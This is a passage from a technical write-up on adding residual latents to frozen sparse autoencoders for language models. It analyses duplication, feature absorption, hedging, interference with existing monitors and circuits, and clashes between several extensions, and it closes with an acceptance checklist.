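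General text is plentiful, unlike domain text, so training could include as much of it as necessary, with the penalty on general-text output proposed earlier. This would target the damage directly instead of letting it fade, but it is untested. Someone who will only analyse documents from the domain can skip the penalty and turn the extension off for everything else.

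## Duplicated, absorbed and mixed features among the new latents

An added latent can reduce the reconstruction error and still be easy to misinterpret. In duplication, it repeats an old latent's direction. In feature absorption, a specific latent also represents a general feature, and the general latent stops firing on inputs where the specific one fires. In feature hedging, a latent mixes in part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own. Researchers have measured absorption and hedging in ordinary SAEs, but nobody seems to have measured either in extensions of a frozen SAE, so predictions for that case have to be derived from the loss.

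### How a new latent duplicates an old one

Suppose a feature with direction d has strength 3 on some token and the frozen SAE reconstructs it with strength 2.4, leaving an error of 0.6 along d. A new latent with decoder direction d and encoder vector 0.2d has a pre-activation of 0.6 on this token, so it corrects the error exactly, but the dictionary then has two latents for one feature.

Training may favour this repair over learning something new. Each repair removes a squared error of only 0.36, but if the feature occurs on one token in 20, the average loss falls by 0.018. Learning a missing technical term of strength 2 that occurs on one token in 1,000 lowers it by 0.004, less than a quarter as much. BatchTopK counteracts this because it ranks latents by activation, so a value of 0.6 is more likely to be dropped than a value of 2. A fixed threshold above 0.6 would stop the duplicate from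 activating. This suggests that a small k gives some protection.

How often old latents undershoot depends on how they were trained. The Qwen SAE may undershoot more than most because Koriagin and colleagues trained it with an L1 penalty, which shrinks activations, as well as BatchTopK. But their results are indirect evidence against widespread duplication. If an old latent undershoots everywhere, its duplicate should fire on general text too, but with k = 5 the added latents almost never fire there. The slight rise in EV on general text at k = 50 could come from duplicates or from latents for general features that the frozen SAE had missed.

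### What the similarity analysis found

The only direct measurement comes from the same study, in which Koriagin and colleagues compared each new latent for UN debates with every frozen latent and kept the highest cosine similarity. SAE Boost's latents tended to have lower maximum similarities than those from Extended SAE or stitching. The researchers plot these values without giving averages, and conclude that SAE Boost learns more complementary features.

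Part of the difference may come from how the latents were initialized, since the stitched latents and those in one version of Extended SAE began as old latents. A baseline for chance similarity would also help. In a space with 3,584 dimensions, like Qwen's residual stream, the closest of 32,768 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.07 with any given direction. Real decoder directions are not random, so a better baseline would be the highest similarity for a latent from a second extension trained on general text.

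For the chemistry extension, the researchers chose five added latents and listed the three most similar frozen latents for each:

| Added latent | Most similar frozen latents |
|---|---|
| Oxygen in chemical contexts | Numerical thresholds; names of people; risk-related phrases |
| Chemical and thermal stability | Durability references; legal protections; safety responsibilities |
| Formation of supramolecular structures | Protein databases; scientific measurements; mineralogy terms |
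| Energy values in chemistry | Chemical reaction terms; calibration concepts; physics discussions |
| Hydrogen chemistry | Personal relationships; compound applications; synthetic processes |

None of the nearest neighbours is an obvious duplicate of its new latent. Some pairs are related in meaning, such as durability and chemical stability, which suggests that the new latent adds detail to something the frozen SAE represents loosely. But the table covers only five hand-picked latents out of 1,024, and it gives labels without cosine similarities. A nearest neighbour could have a similarity of 0.1 or 0.6, and only the higher value would suggest much overlap.

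### What cosine similarity misses

As with stitched latents, a low similarity to every old latent does not rule out duplication, because a new latent can duplicate a combination of old ones. Cosine similarity also does not measure how strongly a latent activates. A new latent with a cosine similarity of only 0.12 to an old direction adds 0.6 along that direction when its activation is 5, as much as the duplicate in the example.

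High similarity between a new latent and an old one can also be harmless. If a threshold holds the old latent at zero on domain text, a new latent with the same decoder direction may fire exactly where the old one fails to, supplying what the original reconstruction was missing.

An analyst can use co-activation to separate these cases by recording, for each new latent, which old latents fire on the same tokens and whether the activations rise and fall together. In the example, the new activation is always a quarter of the old one (0.6 against 2.4), so it adds no information. A new latent that compensates for an old latent's threshold fires mainly where the old latent is inactive. Co-activation doesn't prove duplication, though, because a latent for benzene should nearly always fire alongside one for chemistry.

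A stricter test first refits the old latents' activations. On each token where the new latent fires, it finds the best activations for the old latents already active there, keeping their decoder directions fixed, then recomputes how much the new latent reduces the remaining error. For a pure duplicate, the reduction is zero. Limiting the fit to active latents keeps the test strict, since fifty active directions in 3,584 dimensions would account for only about 1.4% of the squared length of a random new direction.

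Ablation sets a latent to zero and measures the effect, which shows whether the new latent affects the model or a classifier. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) trains a linear probe for each of several classes, sets the latents most relevant to one class to zero, and checks whether only that class's probe gets worse. In an extended autoencoder, one could set a new hydrogen latent to zero and see whether a probe for hydrogen still works. If it does, other latents carry enough of the same information. Karvonen and colleagues prefer ablation to steering as a test of whether a concept has been isolated, because steering a few latents can alter behaviour even when many others also carry the concept.

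The simplest remedy is to delete duplicates after training. With fixed thresholds, deleting one added latent does not change the activations of the others. An apparently untried way to prevent duplicates is to remove from the training target the part of e along the old latents active on that token. A new latent would then not reduce its training loss by correcting the strength of those old latents. However, their undershooting would remain in the error, so EV would be lower.

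Training new latents on the reconstruction error reduces duplication, and Gadgil and colleagues adopted this approach to avoid the redundancy of combining separately trained SAEs. Some duplication can remain because the error still contains part of any feature that the frozen SAE reconstructs imperfectly.

### How absorption works

Absorption requires a hierarchy, in which one feature occurs only when another does. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE with a latent for each feature would have to activate both on "short". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) showed that SAEs instead tend to add the "starts with S" direction to the latent for "short" and leave the general latent inactive on that word.

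Researchers found feature absorption in a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 looks like a good detector of words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of latent 6510's, but its activation is about five times as large, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

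To check that the model uses this component, the researchers asked Gemma for the first letter of "short" and set latents to zero one at a time. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the answer. The effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from the latent's decoder before setting the latent to zero. An analyst relying on cosine similarity alone could easily have dismissed this latent, despite its effect on the answer.

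The sparsity penalty makes this arrangement attractive. Let P be the direction of the general feature and C the direction of the specific one, orthogonal and of unit length. Suppose the two latents have these directions, with δ between 0 and 1:

- **General latent:** encoder P − δC, decoder P
- **Specific latent:** encoder C, decoder C + δP

On a token with both features, the general latent has an activation of 1 − δ and the specific latent has an activation of 1. The output is

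(1 − δ)P + (C + δP) = P + C.

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the activations add up to 2 − δ. An L1 penalty therefore favours δ = 1, where the general latent does not fire. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with BatchTopK. It has no such penalty, but absorption still frees an active latent for use elsewhere. They also found partial absorption, in which the general latent fires weakly instead of switching off. This can happen when feature strengths vary, or when the specific feature occasionally occurs on its own.

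### Measuring absorption

The original metric uses words whose first letter a linear probe identifies correctly but on which none of the main latents for that letter fires. It counts absorption if one other latent is at least slightly aligned with the probe and setting it to zero affects the model's answer clearly more than zeroing any other latent. Chanin and colleagues found some absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more in wider and sparser SAEs.

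This metric is conservative because it misses partial absorption and cases where several latents share the general feature. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has already copied the first letter to the position where it gives the answer, so setting a latent to zero at the original word has little effect.

SAEBench replaces the ablation with a calculation that works at any layer. For each word, it adds up how much the main latents and the other latents contribute along the probe's direction p:

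absorption score = contribution of other latents / (contribution of other latents + contribution of main latents)

A latent's contribution is its activation times the inner product of its decoder direction with p. For latents other than the main ones, only positive contributions count. If the main latent contributes 0.4 and the specific latent 1.2, the score is 0.75. A word scores zero if the main latents account for the whole projection. The final score is the mean over all words that the probe classifies correctly.

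By default, the absorption score counts contributions from any number of other latents, however small. If a main latent contributes 2.0 and ten unrelated latents contribute 0.05 each, the score is 0.2 even though no latent has absorbed anything. The score is therefore more reliable for comparing similar SAEs than for counting cases of absorption. In Karvonen and colleagues' comparison of SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, absorption worsened with size in every design. It worsened least in Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested sets of latents must each reconstruct the activation.

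### Why a frozen general latent cannot switch off

Absorption changes the general latent's encoder from P to P − δC. A frozen latent can't make this change. If it already reconstructs P correctly wherever the specific feature occurs, the error there is C alone. A new latent that outputs C + δP leaves a squared error of

‖C − (C + δP)‖² = δ²,

which is smallest at δ = 0. Including the general direction would not save an active latent either, since the old one fires anyway. The new latent therefore need carry only its own part.

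This follows from the loss, but no experiment has tested it in an extension. It depends on the old latent reconstructing the general feature P at full strength. Suppose a token contains a specific feature C at strength 2 and P at strength 3, and the frozen SAE reconstructs P at only 2.4. The best output for the new latent is then 2C + 0.6P, which has a cosine similarity of about 0.29 with P. This looks like absorption, but the general latent still fires, and the cause is the same undershooting that produces duplicates. The argument also assumes that new latents cannot turn off old ones, so absorption can return if they share a top-k budget.

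Freezing the autoencoder also preserves any absorption already present. When latent 1085 correctly reconstructs both the meaning of "short" and its first letter, the error on that word contains nothing about the letter S, so no new latent learns to represent the S where latent 6510 fails to fire. Similarly, an old chemistry latent that fails to fire on "acid" because a more specific latent covers that word will still fail after the extension. A monitor for the general concept has to include the absorbing latents or use a linear probe.

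Freezing the SAE doesn't prevent absorption in hierarchies that are entirely new. If the frozen SAE lacks both "halogen" and "chlorine", the extension has to learn both, and its "halogen" latent can still change while its "chlorine" latent develops. With k = 5, letting the "chlorine" latent also represent "halogen" saves a fifth of the average budget of active latents on tokens where both features occur. The extension's small size may reduce absorption, but its small k encourages it, and we don't know which effect is stronger.

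*HiPACE* (2026) uses the word "absorption" for a related failure, in which an SAE represents the family ("fruit") and drops the differences between its members ("apple" and "pear"). The paper derives the penalty above which this becomes the cheaper choice when k members of the family are active, each with an individual part of length α:

λ_c = α² k / (k − 1)

Here k is the number of active members, not a sparsity limit. The formula matches a simple comparison in which separate latents add kλ to the loss, while one family latent adds λ plus a lost squared length of kα². With two members and α = 0.5, the two are equal at λ = 0.5. Allowing only a few active latents could have a similar effect in a residual SAE, leaving it with a "halogen" latent but none for chlorine or bromine.

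### Testing and reducing absorption in an extension

The standard first-letter test is a weak test of absorption among the new latents because it uses ordinary vocabulary, on which they should mostly be inactive. The score could stay the same even if absorption among them were severe. A better test would use concept hierarchies from the extension's own domain. For chemistry, one could train a probe to recognise any halogen, find the main latents for that concept, and check which latents contribute along the probe's direction when the text mentions chlorine.

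Counting old and new latents separately is useful. If the main latent is old, its contribution will be the same before and after the extension, and any contribution from a new latent shows how much of the general direction that latent carries. If both are new, ordinary absorption is the likely explanation when the specific latent is strong and the general one is weak or missing. Setting the suspected latent to zero, with and without the probe's direction in its decoder, would confirm that the general component matters, at least in layers early enough for ablation to work. The extensions by Koriagin and colleagues are at layer 24 of their models, so the SAEBench calculation may be the only practical option there.

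Training the residual SAE as a Matryoshka SAE should discourage absorption among its latents. Its smallest set has to reconstruct the error without the specific latents in the larger sets, so a general latent that failed to fire where it should would raise the loss. Other recent designs also target absorption. *C²R* (2026) attributes it to penalties that consider each token in isolation, and reports less of it after adding a term that encourages consistency across tokens. *Tree SAE* (2026) learns an explicit hierarchy of features. These methods could in principle be trained on reconstruction error, but no published work has tested this.

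### How hedging works

Hedging happens when an SAE has a latent for only one of two correlated features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that this latent then includes part of the other feature, because doing so lowers the average squared error. Absorption happens when both features have latents, and it gets worse as the dictionary grows, while hedging gets worse as the dictionary shrinks. Hedging also affects the encoder and decoder in much the same way, whereas absorption makes them differ.

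The simplest demonstration uses a one-latent SAE and two orthogonal features. When the features occur independently, the latent learns the more common one cleanly, but the decoder bias includes the other at a strength equal to that feature's frequency. A residual SAE without an output bias avoids this mistake. When the second feature occurs only with the first, on 20% of the first feature's tokens, the latent mixes the two. Its cosine similarity with the second feature is about a quarter of its similarity with the first.

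That quarter is close to what theory predicts. The best single direction for this data has a second component 0.236 times as large as the first. The sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this mixing, because the second feature never makes the latent fire on additional tokens. If the second feature also occurs alone, a strong enough penalty can prevent the mixing. If the two features tend not to occur together, the latent includes a negative amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty doesn't prevent that.

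The mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found when L0 was too low follows the same pattern. In a simulation with five features, they set L0 to 1.8, below the true average of 2.0. The latents for four of the features then included a positive component of the fifth when the correlation was positive, a negative component when it was negative, and none when it was zero.

### Adding latents to a trainable SAE

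Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language models by adding latents to partly trained SAEs. They reasoned that giving a feature its own latent should remove that feature from the latents that had mixed it in. They trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents, and trained for another 250 million. A control copy received the same extra training without the new latents. For each old latent, they took the difference between its decoder directions in the two versions and measured how much of that difference lay in the space spanned by the new latents. They subtracted the amount that lay in the space spanned by 64 random directions and called the average the hedging degree.

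The hedging degree was measured at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents. It was much higher in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it didn't reach zero at any width. BatchTopK SAEs appeared to hedge more than SAEs with an L1 penalty. The score rises with the number of latents added, until about 250, so it is useful for comparing SAEs but doesn't give the share of latents that are mixed.

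In a case study, the researchers added one latent to an SAE with 8,192. The new latent learned to fire on links to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. The old latent that lost the most along the new latent's direction responds to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links. The "rel" latent had apparently included part of the CSS feature and lost it when that feature got its own latent. This illustrates a mixed latent, but it is only one example, chosen because its change was the largest.

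The old latents in these experiments were free to change. In a frozen SAE, the "rel" latent would have kept its CSS component, and the new latent would have had to adapt to it.

### Hedging in a frozen SAE

Suppose feature B occurs on 20% of the tokens that contain feature A, and both have strength 1 and orthogonal directions. The frozen SAE has a latent for A but none for B. If that latent always fires at 1 on A, its best output is A + 0.2B, because 0.2 is the average amount of B on those tokens. We now add a latent that outputs 0.8B wherever A and B occur together:

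| Tokens containing A | Share | Error of the frozen SAE | Error with a new latent for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 80% | −0.2B | −0.2B |
| A with B | 20% | 0.8B | 0 |
| Mean squared error | | 0.16 | 0.032 |

The new latent removes 80% of the squared error. If the old latent had output A alone, the error would have started at 0.20, but the same kind of latent would have removed all of it. Hedging therefore lowers the frozen SAE's error when it is used without new latents, but leaves an error that one clean latent for B can't fully remove.

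The remaining error, −0.2B, occurs on tokens with A but not B. Latent activations can't be negative, so only another latent whose decoder points towards −B could correct it. That latent would remove a squared error of 0.04 on each of those tokens, compared with 0.64 for the latent for B. Its activation of 0.2 would also rank low under BatchTopK, so training will probably leave the error in place. If a latent does learn the correction, an analyst may mistake it for a genuine feature meaning "A without B".

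The useful new latent should output 0.8B on a token with both A and B, and the full B on a token with B but no A. An encoder direction of B − 0.2A produces this, since its pre-activation is 0.8 in the first case and 1 in the second. The encoder then has a negative A component that the decoder lacks, which resembles the pattern in an absorbed general latent. In an extension, that pattern may just compensate for a mixed old latent.

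Domain text can change these proportions. If B accompanies A on 60% of domain tokens, the frozen SAE's mean squared error rises to 0.40, and one new latent reduces it to 0.016. An extension should therefore remove a larger share of the error when the missing feature is more common in the domain, even though the old mixture remains.

### Finding and reducing mixed latents

The hedging degree measures how old latents move, so it doesn't work on an SAE whose old latents are frozen. One could instead unfreeze a disposable copy, add the new latents to it and train it further, using a second copy as a control. Old latents that lose a large component along a new latent's direction are probably mixed in the original SAE too. This requires two extra training runs but leaves the SAE in use unchanged.

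A check that takes less compute is to average e · v_j, where e is the frozen SAE's error, over the tokens where an old latent i fires and a new latent j doesn't. In the example, this average is −0.2 because the old latent wrongly adds 0.2 of B. The baseline is the same average over tokens where neither fires. An average clearly below the baseline suggests hedging, but an unrelated old latent that often fires alongside i could also produce it. Rescaling i on a few of these tokens and checking whether e · v_j changes in proportion can help distinguish the two.

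The obvious repair is to change the old decoder direction from A + 0.2B to A, but the SAE would then no longer be frozen. Its activations would stay the same, so this wouldn't affect monitors that read them, but it would change circuits and interventions that use the decoder. If the SAE must stay strictly frozen, the mixture is worth recording beside the old label.

The new latents can also hedge among themselves. A residual SAE with 1,024 latents is well within the range of widths where Chanin and colleagues found the most hedging. The comparison is loose, since the residual SAE only has to represent the features that the frozen SAE misses. But if the domain has several thousand such features, many new latents could be mixtures, such as a solvent combined with part of a procedure that often uses it. The hedging degree does apply here, since one can add 64 latents to the residual SAE, leave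 the original SAE frozen, and see whether the first 1,024 new latents change.

More latents should reduce this kind of hedging, but they also make absorption more likely. Matryoshka training has the opposite drawback, because its smallest set of latents behaves like a very narrow SAE and hedges more. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two by giving the smaller sets less weight in the loss. With five nested sets, weighting each set about 0.75 times as heavily as the next larger one outperformed both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on single-latent detection, feature splitting and one test of whether concepts have separate latents. Higher weights did better on a similar test of separation, and the researchers could not explain the disagreement.

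No single weight can suit every feature. In a simulation with three equally common specific features, a weight of 0.25 on the inner set almost eliminated both absorption and hedging. When the three features instead occurred on 2%, 20% and 50% of the general feature's tokens, the best weight still left slight absorption of the rarest and slight hedging of the most common. Term frequencies vary even more widely in a specialised domain, so an extension trained this way would still need checking one hierarchy at a time.

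## Interference with the old latents and between extensions

Adding latents to a frozen SAE can affect work that already relies on it, even if each added latent represents a single new feature. Freezing keeps the old latents' activations unchanged only if each latent has a fixed threshold, so that old and new latents don't compete to be active. Even then, the added latents can change anything that depends on them, such as the reconstruction, and two extensions used together can both correct the same error.

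### What freezing guarantees

When each latent has its own threshold, the activation of old latent i is

f_i(x) = r_i · x + b_i if this exceeds θ_i, and 0 otherwise,

where r_i is the latent's encoder direction (row i of W_enc), b_i is its bias and θ_i is its threshold. No other latent appears in the formula. An extension leaves r_i, b_i and θ_i as they were, so f_i(x) has the same value before and after it for every x, even if the added latents are useless. An SAE that keeps training has no such guarantee. When Chanin and colleagues added a latent for CSS files and trained the whole SAE further, the old "rel" latent changed.

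An SAE trained with BatchTopK has the same guarantee if it keeps its inference threshold, the global value that Bussmann and colleagues estimate from the smallest activations that BatchTopK keeps. Recomputing this threshold with the added latents in the ranking would break the guarantee. If k stays the same, adding latents can only raise the smallest kept activation or leave it unchanged, so some weak old activations could fall below the new threshold.

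The guarantee also holds only for a given x. If a researcher replaces the activations at layer 12 with the extended reconstruction x̂ + ê and leaves out the remaining error, later layers receive different inputs than they would with x̂ alone. The latents of a frozen SAE at layer 24 can then take different values. Adding the remaining error back avoids this because it restores x.

### Displacement under a shared top-k budget

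If old and new latents share a top-k budget, an old activation depends on its competitors as well as on x. Take an SAE with k = 2 and three old latents, A, B and C, and a monitor that raises an alarm when B exceeds 2. We then add a latent N:

| Latent | Pre-activation | Before the extension | After, with a shared k = 2 | After, with separate thresholds of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
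| B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N | 4 | – | 4 | 4 |

With the shared budget, N takes B's place and the alarm does not go off, even though the text, the language model and B's weights have not changed. B still has a value of 3 with separate thresholds.

The r-th strongest old latent stays active only if at most k − r new latents have higher pre-activations. With k = 50, the strongest old latent can stay active when 49 new latents exceed it, but a single one displaces the 50th, so weak activations are the easiest to displace. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the k largest pre-activations are almost always positive for reasonable values of k. The budget therefore rarely has empty places, and a new latent can seldom become active without turning another one off.

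The same crowding occurs within a single TopK SAE. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) studies cases in which rephrasing a text lets a latent from just below the cutoff displace one that was active. It defines an active latent's margin as its score minus the cutoff, and treats it as a warning sign when a large share of examples have a margin below 0.01 at the cutoff. That number depends on the scale of the SAE's scores, so other SAEs may need a different value. Anyone extending an SAE under a shared budget could compute these margins for the latents that their monitors read. Giving the added latents their own thresholds removes the problem.

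### What can change around the old latents

Even when fixed thresholds keep the old activations unchanged, an extension can change other parts of an analysis. Circuits are the clearest case. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which measures how consistent and specific circuits are, runs the language model on x̂ + e, which equals the original activation. After an extension, the same activation has three parts:

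x = x̂ + ê + (e − ê).

The model's output is unchanged, but the error node now contains only e − ê. Under the usual linear approximation, the old error node's effect is exactly the sum of the effects of the added latents and the new error node. These effects can have opposite signs. For example, an old effect of 0.1 could split into 0.3 for one added latent and −0.2 for the new error node. *Decoding Dark Matter* keeps only nodes whose absolute effect exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, the original circuit would have no error node, while the new circuit would have both an added latent and an error node.

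Effects at earlier layers can change too. Some methods treat e as a constant when they calculate gradients. An extension turns part of that constant into latents that respond to x, so gradients can also flow through those latents. Circuits drawn with different dictionaries are therefore hard to compare, even if the old latents have identical activations. The problem may not arise on general text. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a latent gets a nonzero score only if its activation differs between a clean input and a corrupted version. If the whole extension is inactive on both inputs, the circuit stays the same. When the extension does fire, the change is largely intended, since Engels and colleagues note that large error terms make circuits hard to interpret.

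A classifier with fixed weights on the old latents gives the same output as before. Retraining it on all the latents can change it a lot, because a new latent may replace an old one as the best predictor. A classifier that takes the reconstruction as input now receives x̂ + ê instead of x̂. The extension also changes the input to any alarm based on the size of the reconstruction error. If someone uses a large error to flag unfamiliar text, a chemistry extension will lower the error on chemistry text, which may then no longer be flagged.

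Monitors that read only the old latents' activations are unaffected, so they still miss what they missed before. But a domain concept can now be split between an old latent and an added one. For example, an old latent might respond to poisons in general and an added one to a particular class of nerve agents. Anyone who searches for the concept or tries to delete it has to include both.

A gender-removal test by Gadgil and colleagues gives some evidence of what happens when people miss one of those places. A combination of eight SAEs trained from different random starts scored 0.021 on professors and nurses, less than half the expanded SAE's score. It also scored lower on the other three pairs of professions, though not always by a clear margin. The researchers suggest that the combined dictionary had more than 20 similar latents for gender, so some remained after they deleted the top 20.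 A frozen SAE and an extension trained on its error should overlap less than eight separately trained SAEs, but the same mistake is possible.

### How an added latent harms general text

Like a stitched latent, an added latent with activation g and a unit decoder direction v changes the squared error on a token by

g² − 2g(v · e).

If the frozen SAE's error has no component along v, the new latent increases the squared error by g². This happens when the latent fires on a token where its direction is absent, or where the old latents already supply it.

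Ambiguous words are a likely cause of interference. In chemistry text, "reduction" usually means a gain of electrons, so a latent that detects the word corrects the reconstruction error about as well as one that detects the concept. On a news article about tax reduction, the word-detecting latent adds a chemical direction that the activation doesn't contain. SAE Boost trains only on domain text, so its loss never includes examples like this.

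Such mistakes have little effect on EV. Suppose general text has a variance of 100, the frozen SAE leaves a squared error of 28, and an added latent fires wrongly with strength 5 on one token in 100. The squared error on those tokens nearly doubles to 53, but the average over all tokens rises only to 28.25, so EV falls from 0.720 to 0.7175.

Koriagin and colleagues ran their general-text measurements with one extension active at a time. The last Llama Scope rows are run together in circulating copies of their results, so the values for those rows in the table below were assigned by matching them to the percentage changes printed beside them.

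| SAE | Extension | General EV | General cross-entropy | General L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 0.719 | 2.385 | 50 |
| | Chemistry | 0.717 | 2.390 | 51 |
| | Russian | 0.719 | 2.385 | 50 |
| | UN debates | 0.719 | 2.386 | 50 |
| Llama Scope | None | 0.672 | 2.599 | 55 |
| | Chemistry | 0.672 | 2.596 | 55 |
| | Russian | 0.676 | 2.612 | 55 |
| | UN debates | 0.671 | 2.585 | 56 |

No extension changes EV by more than 0.6% or cross-entropy by more than 0.54%. This is good evidence that a fully trained extension does little damage on average. Residual SAEs trained on too little text did far more damage. On Llama Scope, the Russian extension slightly improves EV but makes the model's predictions slightly worse, and the UN extension does the reverse, so both measures are worth checking.

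The L0 values are reported as whole numbers, which can hide a small increase in activations. An L0 reported as 50 both before and after the extension could have risen from 49.6 to 50.4, which would mean an average of 0.8 added latents firing per token. A document of 1,000 tokens could then contain hundreds of false "chemistry" activations without a visible change in L0. These would matter to an analyst who reads the added latents' labels, though not to someone who only needs accurate reconstruction.

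### Two extensions that correct the same error

Suppose two residual SAEs, trained separately on the same frozen SAE, have outputs ê₁ and ê₂. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the changes in mean squared error that each causes alone. As with two stitched latents, using both changes the error by

Δ₁ + Δ₂ + 2 mean (ê₁ · ê₂).

The last term measures how much the two extensions interfere. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) describes the decoder interference between two latents as the inner product of their directions times the average product of their activations. The last term is twice the sum of this quantity over every pair with one latent from each extension. Interference requires both factors to be nonzero, so a chemistry latent and a Russian latent can have identical directions without harm if they never fire on the same token.

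The worst case is a component c that the frozen SAE misses in both domains, such as the style of formal reports. Each residual SAE finds c in its target and learns it. On a token where the frozen SAE's error is exactly c, either extension alone reduces the error to zero. Together they output 2c, so the error becomes

c − 2c = −c,

and the squared error is as large as it was with no extension at all. A third extension that had also learned c would leave −2c, with four times the original squared error.

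Real extensions capture only part of a missing component c. If each supplies a share s of c, one extension leaves an error of (1 − s)c and two leave (1 − 2s)c. Adding the second reduces the size of the error if s is below two thirds and increases it if s is above. Two good extensions can therefore overshoot a shared feature enough to make its reconstruction worse than with one alone, even though adding a second mediocre extension to a first would improve it.

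### Results with three extensions

Koriagin and colleagues write the combined reconstruction as x̂ plus the sum of all the extensions' outputs, as if each output were a separate part of the error. Separate training doesn't ensure this, so they tested it by activating the chemistry, Russian and UN extensions together. They did the same for Extended SAE and stitching:

| Test text (EV of the frozen SAE) | Method | EV, one extension | EV, three extensions | L0, one → three | General EV, three extensions |
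|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN debates (0.693) | SAE Boost | 0.774 | 0.770 | 61 → 62 | 0.715 |
| | Extended SAE | 0.774 | 0.760 | 64 → 67 | 0.708 |
| | Stitching | 0.703 | 0.670 | 57 → 59 | 0.674 |
| Chemistry (0.571) | SAE Boost | 0.716 | 0.711 | 52 → 54 | 0.712 |
| | Extended SAE | 0.726 | 0.712 | 56 → 61 | 0.704 |
| | Stitching | 0.590 | 0.510 | 49 → 51 | 0.685 |
| Russian (0.455) | SAE Boost | 0.725 | 0.714 | 62 → 66 | 0.713 |
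| | Extended SAE | 0.741 | 0.720 | 71 → 81 | 0.701 |
| | Stitching | 0.505 | 0.503 | 60 → 62 | 0.677 |

SAE Boost loses 0.4 to 1.1 points of domain EV when the other two extensions are also active, and Extended SAE loses 1.4 to 2.1. With stitching, the combined SAE does worse on UN debates and chemistry than the frozen SAE alone. Leask and colleagues found that inserting latents that overlap with old ones raises the error, and here all three sets of new latents came from copies of the same old latents.

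With SAE Boost, general EV falls from 0.719 to three values between 0.712 and 0.715. The three should be identical, because they describe the same combined SAE on general text. Measurement noise is therefore probably about 0.003, nearly as large as the losses on UN debates and chemistry. The fall in general EV is larger than the sum of the losses from single extensions, about 0.002. Overlap between the extensions would explain this, but noise might too.

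Activating the chemistry and UN extensions on Russian text adds about four active latents per token, compared with one or two on the other domains' text, and lowers EV by 1.1 points. An extension that is rarely active on general web text can therefore still be active in another specialised domain. Perhaps the extensions' thresholds, which were set on chemistry and UN text, don't suit activations as unfamiliar as the Russian ones.

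The three domains also have little in common, so this is an easy test. Koriagin and colleagues trained extensions for seven languages and plotted the added latents on a two-dimensional map. The latents for Russian and Polish formed neighbouring clusters, as did those for Italian and Portuguese, and for German and Dutch. Distances on such maps are only a rough guide, but related languages seem much more likely to share missing components. Combining the Italian and Portuguese extensions would be a harder test, but Koriagin and colleagues don't report one.

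### Training in sequence or switching by domain

One way to prevent double correction is to train the second extension after the first. The frozen SAE and the first extension stay fixed, and the new target is e − ê₁. If the first extension supplies c, the target no longer contains it. The second extension's latents can still take x as input, so the extensions have to be trained in order but can run in parallel afterwards.

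The drawback is that the extensions now depend on each other. If chemistry came first, the UN extension has no latent for c, so switching off the chemistry extension on UN text brings that error back. Retraining the chemistry extension means retraining the UN one too. The UN extension may also learn to undo false activations from the chemistry extension, using latents that point in the opposite direction and have no meaning of their own. *ReSAE*, which before training removes what another layer can predict, has a related drawback. On Pythia-1.4B, ordinary SAEs did better in several settings of a test that deletes latents to remove a spurious correlation, probably because the predictable part contained useful information.

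The alternative is to train the extensions separately and activate only the one that matches the text. The results for single extensions then apply, and new extensions don't affect old ones. Switch SAE, a design that Gadgil and colleagues mention, also selects one of several expert SAEs for each input, but trains them together. Switching is easy when the source of a document is known, as with an archive of UN speeches. Otherwise it requires a classifier, whose errors become errors in the analysis. Switching also doesn't help with text that needs two extensions, such as a Russian article about chemistry, which is where the extensions are most likely to overlap. A monitor also has to distinguish between a latent that is zero because its concept is absent and one that is zero because its extension is off.

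The three-domain results suggest that switching would gain at most about one point of EV, so there is little reason to build a domain classifier for it. But if the domain of each document is already known, switching is the safest choice. Sequential training makes more sense for related domains that often occur in the same documents. Another option is to train a single extension on text from all of them.

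### An acceptance check

These checks test whether an extension is harmless, which doesn't mean that its latents are meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with partly random weights could match fully trained ones on cross-entropy. The cheapest and strictest check comes first:

1. **Identical old activations.** Run the frozen and extended SAEs on the same stored activations, from both general and domain text, and compare every old latent. Any difference beyond numerical rounding means that the latents share a budget or that a threshold has changed, and the extension should go no further until someone has fixed it. Keeping the old encoder as a separate computation avoids most rounding differences.
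2. **General EV and cross-entropy.** Measure both on held-out general text, with and without the extension. For cross-entropy, compare the increase over the original activations, since totals hide small changes. Koriagin and colleagues' single extensions changed both by well under 1%, so a larger loss suggests too little training or a badly set threshold. List the tokens whose squared error rose most, because an average can hide them.
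3. **Firing rates of the new latents on general text.** Record a rate for each latent as well as the total, to at least two decimal places, along with the mean of ‖ê‖². A million tokens should give about 100 examples of a latent that fires once in 10,000. Read the passages for the most active latents. If a latent fires on the wrong sense of a word, raise its threshold or delete it.
4. **All extensions together.** Repeat the measurements of EV, cross-entropy and firing rates with every extension active, on general text, on each domain and on documents that mix domains. For each pair, compute 2 mean (ê₁ · ê₂). If it is positive and large compared with the error that either extension removes, the two probably share a component, and one of them needs retraining on what the other leaves. Adding another extension or changing a threshold means repeating this step.
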